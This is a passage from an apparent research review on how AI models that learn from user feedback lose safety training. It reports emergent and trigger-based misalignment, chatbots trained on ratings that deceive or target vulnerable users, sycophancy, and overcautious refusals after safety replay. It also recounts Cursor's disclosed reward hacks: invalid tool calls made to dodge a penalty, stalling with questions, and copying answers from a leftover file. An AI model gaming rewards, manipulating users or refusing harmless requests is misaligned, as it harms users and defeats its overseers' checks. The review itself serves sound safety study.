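Accuracy on the customer's task was only slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, at 22.0% compared with 24.8% on maths and 94.4% compared with 95.4% on reviews. Elastic weight consolidation did much worse on code, where the success rate fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. Dark experience replay also remained effective when the share of harmful examples in the maths data rose to 30%, with the model answering 4.8% of harmful requests, compared with 7.1% for Lisa. With Learning without Forgetting, the model answered 55.6% of harmful requests when only 20% of the data was harmful. The scores for Learning without Forgetting at 10% are identical to those for clean data on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error.

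Alssum and colleagues conclude that dark experience replay gives the best balance of safety and usefulness, although it does not always have the lowest rate of harmful answers. When they repeated the maths experiment with other models, harmful answers fell from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B. They did not repeat the other two tasks with these models, so the evidence that the method works across model families comes only from maths.

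The main drawback of dark experience replay is excessive caution. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, models protected by this method refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The stored examples were all harmful requests paired with refusals. Adding some of the harmless lookalikes from the original safety training might reduce the unnecessary refusals.

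Earlier attempts to mix in safety data were less successful. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca with 1,000 safety examples added, it gave the most harmful kind of reply 22.1% of the time, compared with 31.8% without those examples and 5.5% before fine-tuning. They point out that OpenAI had made the model safe with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while the examples they added were only written refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, the replayed examples came from the same collection that the model had originally learned safety from. A developer who still has the original safety data can probably protect a model better than a customer who has to guess what that data contained.

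### Which examples do the damage

A developer without suitable safety data could instead leave out the most damaging examples. To find them, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the length of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on that example would change the weights. They trained two models on different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly. Qwen2.5-7B originally answered 2.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The rate rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection, and 5.8% after training on examples with gradients close to the median length. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

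The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 for the middle group, and were not about dangerous subjects. Chat models usually reply in full sentences, so they give one-word answers a low probability. If the model gives the word "Positive" a probability of 1%, the loss for that token is 4.6 and the gradient that raises its score is 99% of its maximum size. In a long answer, most tokens are easy to predict, so the average gradient is much smaller.

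Bach and colleagues think that large-gradient examples make a model revert towards its pretrained behaviour, because pretraining used far more text than safety training did. In their measurements, these examples did leave the models closer to the pretrained version and further from the safe one. However, the film reviews in *Unforgotten Safety* also had very short answers, yet they did the least damage of the three clean datasets. Answer length is therefore at best a rough guide to how much a dataset will harm safety.

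Their filter works on each batch during training:

1. Calculate the loss for every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%.
2. Calculate the length of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median length, up to 20% of the original batch.

The main experiment came closer to continual learning than most, because three models were trained on four datasets in turn: Dolly, maths problems, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over the four stages.

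| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA, which keeps the adapters for different tasks from overlapping | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Gradient filter | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Random selection helped a little because the model trained on less data, but the filter did much better with the same number of examples. Shrinking large gradients instead of removing the examples lowered the rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%, so the content of these examples matters as well as the size of the steps. Even the filtered models lost some of their safety training. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B also varied greatly between stages, averaging 18.3% with a standard deviation of 17.3 points.

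Filtering made training take about 50% longer because it requires a separate gradient for each candidate example. It can also slow the learning of new skills. Right after maths training, the filtered Qwen3-4B solved 69.9% of the problems and the ordinary one 76.6%. By the end of the sequence, the filtered model solved 61.8% and the ordinary one 40.4%, because the filtered model forgot less. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but lowered average task performance by another 0.8 to 1.9 points.

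When a system learns from users, a curt correction might do more harm than a long one. A developer who filters out surprising examples may also discard the most informative feedback.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model unsafe even if it still refuses harmful requests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideas, and suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers 20%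 of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

Models trained on secure code did not show this broad change. Neither did models trained to obey harmful requests, whereas the insecure-code models typically kept refusing them. The change also did not appear in models trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a stated reason, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code. An assistant that secretly gives people flawed code resembles a malicious character, and the model may learn that character along with the code.

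*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Replications have made the effect look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They used 240 unfinished sentences instead of the original eight questions, which the first team had picked because the answers were striking. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the first team had seen the effect only 6% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as affected if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code did, which excluded ordinary damage from fine-tuning. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B,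 which both have more than 200 billion weights, met this standard in both training runs.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found a decline in every large model it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compared eight open models on 13 datasets, found no clear relationship with model size. The results may differ partly because it measured several behaviours separately. Deception increased fairly consistently across models, and a low overall rate could hide large changes in particular behaviours. The same fine-tuning made all the models less coherent, so some of the strange answers may reflect general damage.

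Researchers also disagree about whether developers can prevent the effect by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the weights every few steps and looked for the last checkpoint that was still as safe as its secure-code counterpart. By that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1's came after eight of 40 steps. Betley and colleagues, however, found that a 32-billion-weight Qwen model kept improving at its task after the misalignment began to appear, and they doubt that early stopping would be enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Early stopping seems worth trying, but developers would have to check that it works for their model.

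### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Mixing bad training examples with good ones can hide the resulting misalignment from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

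The team got similar results by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test. The rate rose to 22.3% when the model was instructed to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data. Some misalignment of this kind appeared even with 5% insecure code.

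Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, the rate of misaligned answers in the Python format fell to 0.41%. This is still about ten times the rate without the trigger, but it suggests that continued training on good data can gradually reduce misalignment.

These findings also raise a doubt about the results for dark experience replay, because Alssum and colleagues tested the models trained on 10% harmful data with standard collections of harmful requests. A model could pass such tests but fail when a request resembles its training data. Qi and colleagues built an extreme case by adding three meaningless words to each harmful training example and mixing in 100 refusals. The model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests ending with the three words. A developer can look for accidental triggers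 by writing test questions in the style of the latest training data, but an attacker's triggers are much harder to guess. The impossibility result for black-box tests shows that no number of questions can rule out a failure after the next update.

### From one round of fine-tuning to a stream of feedback

Most of these experiments use a single round of fine-tuning, often on models with 2 to 8 billion weights. A service that learns from its users may update a much larger model hundreds of times.

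Data from a live service are probably less damaging in one respect, because ratings and kept edits train a model on its own answers, which tends to reduce forgetting and may also reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give false answers to trivia questions when instructed to, then asked them other questions with the same instruction. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own false answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited, but Qwen3-32B did not.

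However, users may reward insecure code or subtly wrong advice because they do not notice the flaw. The finding that 5% insecure code leaves a hidden effect is therefore the most worrying one for live learning. The comparison is imperfect because the bad examples in these experiments all shared one deliberate flaw, whereas honest mistakes on many subjects might not give a model any particular character. Betley and colleagues mention one experiment that used incorrect answers written by people. It also produced broad misalignment, but mostly in models that had become incoherent, which a developer would probably notice.

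The best reason for optimism is that developers can add safety data to every update. In *Unforgotten Safety*, 250 safety examples for 5,000 maths problems were enough to preserve safety, and with 50 the rate of harmful answers rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Adding so few examples takes little computation, even for a service with several updates a day. But replayed refusals protect mainly against harmful requests. They may not stop a model from giving bad advice in response to an innocent question, and the experiment does not show whether the excessive caution would grow over many updates.

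Safety may also fail more suddenly than other abilities. Bach and colleagues draw on earlier work that found a "safety basin", a region of weight settings where a model stays safe. Outside it, safety collapses abruptly. Suppose each update moves the weights 1% of the way to the edge. If all updates push in the same direction, the model reaches the edge after 100 updates, or about three weeks on Cursor's five-hour cycle. If the directions are random, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so the model needs about 10,000 updates, or nearly six years. Models' tendency to revert towards pretrained behaviour suggests that updates share a direction, but the evidence for it is preliminary. Measuring how far each version's weights have moved from the original would give an earlier warning than counting harmful answers.

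Early stopping is harder to apply to a stream, because new feedback keeps arriving after the model has learned what it can from that kind of example. Recovery from misalignment may also be temporary. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equal, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper takes this as a sign that earlier demonstrations overstated how robust emergent misalignment is. A model that updates every few hours could therefore change its behaviour again soon after passing a safety test.

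## Experiments on learning from users' approval

A model trained on users' ratings learns to give replies that users like. Users often like accurate and helpful replies, but they may also like flattery or reports of success that they cannot check. To study what models learn from approval, researchers have mostly simulated users with language models, because an experiment that might manipulate real people would be hard to justify.

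### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their test conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

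| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking software returns an error that the user cannot see | Claim that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
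| Politics | The user's question reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training followed a cycle that a company could run on real ratings:

1. The current chatbot talks to the simulated users.
2. The system counts the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignores the rest.
3. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the chatbot more likely to give the approved replies and less likely to give the others. Unlike methods that need preference pairs, it can learn from separate ratings.
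4. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to sell medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained chatbot called her plan clever. The same training made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights behave much worse.

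The chatbot learned only from its own replies. Learning this way limited forgetting in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, but it gives little protection if the reward favours harm. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models, so the study is mainly historical evidence of how these models failed. The incentive it describes would still apply to a newer model trained on similar ratings.

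### When only a few users reward harm

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who approved of such encouragement, and others who did not. The background notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while giving the others suitable advice.

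A hypothetical example shows why a small minority can be enough. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating if 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7.94 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8.02 |

The majority's ratings keep the chatbot from encouraging everyone, but it can still treat the minority differently. The developer would see the average rise by only 0.08 points, and the whole increase would come from users the chatbot had harmed.

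If the chatbot cannot be sure whether a user is gameable, encouragement raises its expected rating in this example only when the probability that the user is gameable is above 60%. Williams and colleagues tested a similar situation by giving both kinds of user identical opening messages, so that the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. In another test, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target users who liked red. Removing words such as "gullible" from user profiles would therefore not prevent targeting if other details are associated with the same ratings.

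### Why safety data and filters did not solve the problem

Williams and colleagues added examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Alssum and colleagues had much more success with replayed refusals, but in most of their experiments the new training data was unrelated to the refusals. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the simulated users kept rewarding the behaviour that the safety examples were meant to prevent. A chatbot can satisfy both the users and the safety training by behaving well on the safety examples and badly in therapy conversations.

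The team also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried filtering with a general question about harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point harm score with a strict limit. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

The filters failed for two reasons. In the therapy and politics settings, they removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the filters missed subtler manipulation. For example, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking. The filter missed this even though it had access to the software error and instructions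 to treat hiding the error as deception.

Ordinary safety tests also missed much of the change. Scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language often stayed about the same after training, and when only 2% of users were gameable, they did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data to the training improved some scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. To find that behaviour, a tester would have had to include users like those the chatbot had learned to target. A model can also behave differently in the conversations used for training if developers tell it which ones those are.

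Reading the chatbot's written reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem either. In one test, a restaurant owner who had stopped using methamphetamine three days earlier asked about taking a small dose to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it wrote in its reasoning that the drug would help him keep his job, and told him to take it. When the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it warned him against a relapse. The reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user, although the team had not trained the chatbot on written reasoning.

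### How much sycophancy comes from preference data

Sycophancy means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when training on preferences makes sycophancy more common. The paper cites an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model, which learns from such choices to score new replies, can pick up the same preference.

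In an idealised version of the training, each reply's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favors replies with higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply gets a reward one point higher than every correction. Agreement rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. If corrections get the extra point instead, agreement falls to 8% and 3% respectively.

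The average reward does not always predict whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing replies get −1, but the other tenth are charming and get 3. Agreement then has the lower average reward, −0.6, and training with β = 0.1 reduces it from 20% to about 19%. With β = 1, the charming replies become common enough to raise agreement to 37%. Ten updates with β = 0.1, each starting from the latest version, have the same effect as one with β = 1. Agreement would stay below its starting level for the first five updates and then rise above it, so tests after the early updates would be falsely reassuring.

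Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The team then used a reward model to choose the best of several replies from a language model. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

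Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy by testing 13 checkpoints, from pretraining to release, across five model families. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured two kinds of sycophancy: following a claim included with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and abandoning a correct answer after the user objected.

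Claims in the question already influenced every pretrained model, and a professor's claims did so more than an unreliable stranger's. Later training made models more confident in their own answers, which can hide this influence. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 30%, multiplying the suggestion's odds by 2.7 changes its answer. If it starts at 95% and 2%, the same influence leaves the right answer far ahead.

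The tendency to abandon an answer under pressure mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models usually kept their answers, especially the ones they were most confident about. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least confident about, and between 6% and 52% of the correct answers they were most confident about.

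This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, so preference data cannot be its only cause. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models. Yao and colleagues could not identify what caused this difference. Preference labels can also come from another model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human approval. The main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion weights and used only a single letter as the answer, so longer replies might give different results.

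Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that bias may be stronger when people rate replies to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in the question. This matters for systems that learn in use, because the person who clicks thumbs up is usually the person who asked, while paid raters often judge replies to other people's questions. Williams and colleagues add that a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its replies, so it cannot adapt its manipulation to that person.

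### A student who wants homework that does not look like AI

A model can also learn things from approval that its developer could not have known in advance. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model through conversations with three simulated users. A student wanted maths homework without signs of AI writing, such as bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments.

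A judge model scored each reply +1, 0 or −1 based on the user's next message, so users did not need to click on ratings. If the message contained a useful correction, the judge also turned it into a short hint. The system added the hint to the original request, calculated how likely the model was to choose each word, and then trained the model towards those probabilities without the hint. It updated the weights after every 16 examples.

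The table gives the average number of sessions before the model's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row. The first message never mentioned the preference, so the model had to learn it from earlier sessions.

| User | One model learning from all three users | Separate model for each user | Frozen model with saved memory (Mem0), separate for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
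| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |

The shared model learned fastest. With a separate model for each user, changing the weights took 15.0 sessions on average, compared with 15.1 for saved memory. Saved memory may therefore be the better choice for a single user with a simple style preference, since it is easier to inspect and undo.

Users can approve of a response for bad reasons. The student rewards plain formatting, which is harmless in itself, to hide the use of AI. The measure of success covers only style, so it does not show whether the homework was correct or whether the model became more willing to help with deception elsewhere. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could corrupt a model that learns this way, and that the model's weights may contain private information about its user.

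### Better signals and later ratings

On most questions in the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the reward was higher when the model corrected the user, and on those questions, optimising for the reward more strongly made the model more accurate. These experiments therefore do not show that developers should ignore approval, and one response to the problem is to keep learning from it while correcting its known biases.

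Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example where agreement earns one extra point, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that their correction changes the result of training the least of all those that prevent an increase in sycophancy. They did not test the full method, but cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Agreement with a false belief is hard to detect in practice, since both the belief and the agreement may be implied. A model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to flatter users in ways the detector misses.

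Another approach is to ask for the rating later. A user who believes that a hotel booking succeeded may give a high rating straight away, but not after arriving to find no room. Waiting for real outcomes slows learning, so *RLHS* (2025) simulates them. The evaluator sees what would probably happen if the user followed the advice before rating the reply.

*RLHS* compared this method with ordinary immediate feedback in three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people. Models trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome served users' real interests significantly better, and users remained highly satisfied. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks. These results directly support the view that much of the problem comes from asking for ratings too early.

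A later rating helps only if it comes after the harm becomes visible. For example, a rating given a week after someone starts smoking could still reward bad advice. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, users who tried something risky had a good experience at first and rated the chatbot highly afterwards. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many stages.

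Later ratings let users judge a reply when they know more. Training a model to maximise approval over a long conversation differs because it also gives the model more chances to influence the user's judgement. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns, but training was too unstable for the result to be conclusive.

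### What simulated users can show about real ones

Simulated users are good for testing whether a training method will exploit a given weakness. Researchers can change one trait, keep everything else the same and repeat the conversation thousands of times without harming anyone.

But these experiments cannot show how common the weakness is. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure and made the booking software fail every time, and they acknowledge that parts of the advice setting are unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. This is plausible, but the model would also have to be able to recognise those users and get fairly consistent ratings from them, as it did with the simulated users. They also cite a 2024 study of real people by Wen and colleagues, in which human feedback taught models to mislead their raters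 on factual and coding questions, where the stakes were lower.

Newer simulators learn from records of real conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained models to predict a person's next message, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of text. Some of the data included people's explanations of their messages, so the simulator also writes a thought that the chatbot cannot see. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) similarly adds hidden reactions and ratings, and reports more realistic behaviour than from models that were only told to act as users.

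People do not always say what they think of a reply, so a system like the one built by Wang and colleagues, which evaluates replies by the user's next message, could miss dissatisfaction. A simulator with realistic hidden reactions could help developers measure how often this happens. Developers would still learn little from it about outcomes that people never report to the chatbot, such as whether they later regretted taking its advice.

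## What deployed systems that learn from users have shown

Companies have trained models on users' reactions for more than a decade. They began with advertising, where a click usually arrives within minutes and a wrong guess does little harm. Language models that learn from their users are newer, and most of the public information about them comes from the companies that sell them.

### Advertising and recommendation

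*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan and colleagues, 2013) describes an early Google system that estimated the chance that someone would click on an advertisement and adjusted its weights as new clicks came in. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a search and an advertisement by a weight and converts the total into a probability. It could handle billions of features, but it had only one layer, so it was not a deep network. The system predicted each result before training on it, so engineers could continuously test the model on new data without setting any aside.

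*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He and colleagues, 2014) reports how much Facebook gained by training its model on more recent data. The model fed the output of decision trees into a logistic regression, so it was not a deep network either. The team trained it on one day of data and tested it on the following days. Retraining daily instead of weekly lowered the prediction error by about 1%. The gain on any one advertisement was small, but it applied across a service with about 750 million daily users.

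He and colleagues also describe how live learning can fail without an attacker. People do not report that they ignored an advertisement, so the software waits for a set time and records "no click" if none has arrived. If a technical fault delays the click data, the software records nearly every advertisement as ignored. The model then learns to predict almost no clicks, and the company shows fewer advertisements because they seem worthless. To prevent this, He and colleagues suggest automatically cutting the model off from new training data when the data change suddenly.

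ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reported results for deep networks in *Monolith* (Liu and colleagues, 2022). Most of the weights in such a network sit in large tables with a row for each user or item. Monolith copies the changed rows to the live model every few minutes and updates the rest of the network much less often. On a public advertising dataset, the model reached an AUROC of about 79.4% without live updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and 79.80% with updates every 30 minutes. In a week-long test on real traffic, ByteDance reports that live training improved AUROC by roughly 14% to 18%. The paper gives only percentages for that test, so it is hard to say why the gain was so much larger.

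Frequent retraining therefore has a long record of working on this kind of task, including with deep networks. But each of these models outputs a single probability, that of a click, and learns from whether the click happened. When a language model learns from clicks on a thumbs-up button, a click is only an indirect measure of whether the answer was good.

### Cursor's Tab

Code completion is the closest that language models have come to the advertising case. Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject its suggestions within seconds. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company turns these decisions into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward is

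0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

At a 20% chance, the expected reward is −0.05, so it is better to show nothing. The break-even point is 25%. The real reward also depends on how long a suggestion is and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with the policy-gradient rule. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer code suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. These figures imply that users saw fewer unwanted suggestions but accepted about as many as before. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

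A company can get part of this benefit without changing the language model. Jain cites a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small logistic regression with 11 inputs to score suggestions and hid any that scored below 15%. A filter like this is easy to inspect and replace, but it cannot use what the large model has learned about code, which is why Cursor chose to train Tab itself.

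GitHub also retrains its models often, but runs more checks before release. It trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's edit suggestions. Each candidate goes through offline tests, then a trial by GitHub staff, then an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while the others keep the old one.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands at a user's request, does much larger jobs than Tab. Each five-hour training cycle uses billions of tokens from people's work with the current checkpoint. Cursor releases the updated checkpoint only if it shows no significant losses on a set of tests. Jackson and colleagues name only one of these tests, the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.

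Their report gives these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, and an A/B test is better evidence than comparing last month's users with this month's because it assigns users at random. However, the figures are Cursor's own, and the report does not give the original rates, the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error, so outsiders cannot tell how precise the figures are. The faster replies could also explain some of the drop in complaints.

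The first two measures also resemble the feedback that Composer learns from, so training that rewards kept edits should increase the number of kept edits whether or not the code improves. A stronger test would measure something the reward leaves out, such as the number of faults that appear in the code a month later.

### Two reward hacks in live use

Cursor disclosed two cases of reward hacking by Composer. The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files or run programs. The training system originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the negative reward.

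The policy-gradient rule explains how a model can learn to make invalid calls without ever training on them. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the baseline is the average reward over all tasks, 0.7. On some hard tasks, valid calls lead to success only 20% of the time. Their average reward is 0.5 below the baseline, so training makes them less likely on those tasks. Invalid calls are left out of the calculation, so they gain the probability that valid calls lose. If invalid calls count as failures, their reward is 0.7 below the baseline, compared with 0.5 for valid calls, so they no longer have an advantage. This matches Cursor's fix, which was to include the invalid calls as negative examples.

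The second case was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the model kept benefiting even when it asked too many. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of replies containing edits would have dropped steeply without intervention. The company noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward, but has not said exactly how.

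Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while people trying to finish their work notice when the model doesn't help. Jackson and colleagues also write that each hack serves as a kind of bug report, and that a higher reward means a better model by definition if the reward captures what users want.

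Both hacks happened because that condition failed. Users may well have disliked the tasks that ended in invalid calls, but the system discarded those examples, so their dislike could not affect the model. Cursor credits its monitoring, not complaints, with catching the second hack. Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulations, where no users are involved. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's announcement of a later version, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, Cursor used automated monitoring tools to discover that the model had recovered part of the answer from a leftover temporary file.

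User feedback is probably most helpful when a fault is obvious, such as code that does not run, and least helpful when the fault is a hidden security flaw.

A remark by Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, better supports Cursor's preference for training on real use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks that work only there. Training on real sessions removes that opportunity. Cassano declined to describe Composer's reward signal in the interview, so outsiders cannot check it for other weaknesses.

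### Why Cursor still trains in simulation

Cursor has far more user data than most companies, yet it does most of Composer's training before users see the model. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that live training is still inefficient. Expensive processors sit idle for long periods because the company waits for feedback on the current version before it calculates the next one.

A simulation also allows a fairer comparison between answers. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's computing infrastructure, explains in the same interview that a model can try one simulated task 16 or 128 times, while a real user normally sees a single attempt. Suppose half of all requests are easy and the model's answers to them satisfy users 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and its answers satisfy users 10% of the time. With one attempt per request, the reward mostly reflects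 how easy the request was, and its variance, a measure of spread, is 0.25. Comparing attempts at the same request removes the differences in difficulty and reduces the variance to 0.09. A live system in this example would need nearly three times as many attempts to estimate the effect of a change equally well.

A failed attempt in live training also wastes a customer's time, whereas one in simulation wastes some computing time. Cassano says that people will not use a bad model, so it would never get the feedback it needs to improve. Cursor therefore teaches Composer reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Dzhulgakov describes live training as an extra improvement added at the end.

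The next version, Composer 2.5, also relied heavily on simulation. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor also trained it with short hints about its mistakes, much as Wang and colleagues did with their simulated student and teachers. The announcement does not mention feedback from live users, so it is unclear how much such feedback contributed.

Composer may also lose what it has learned from its users. Composer 2 and 2.5 are both modified versions of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*, Cursor's developer told two committees of the US Congress that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. A different base model would start without the weight changes that came from users. Cursor would still have its logs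 and reward rules, but the logs would be off-policy because another model generated them.

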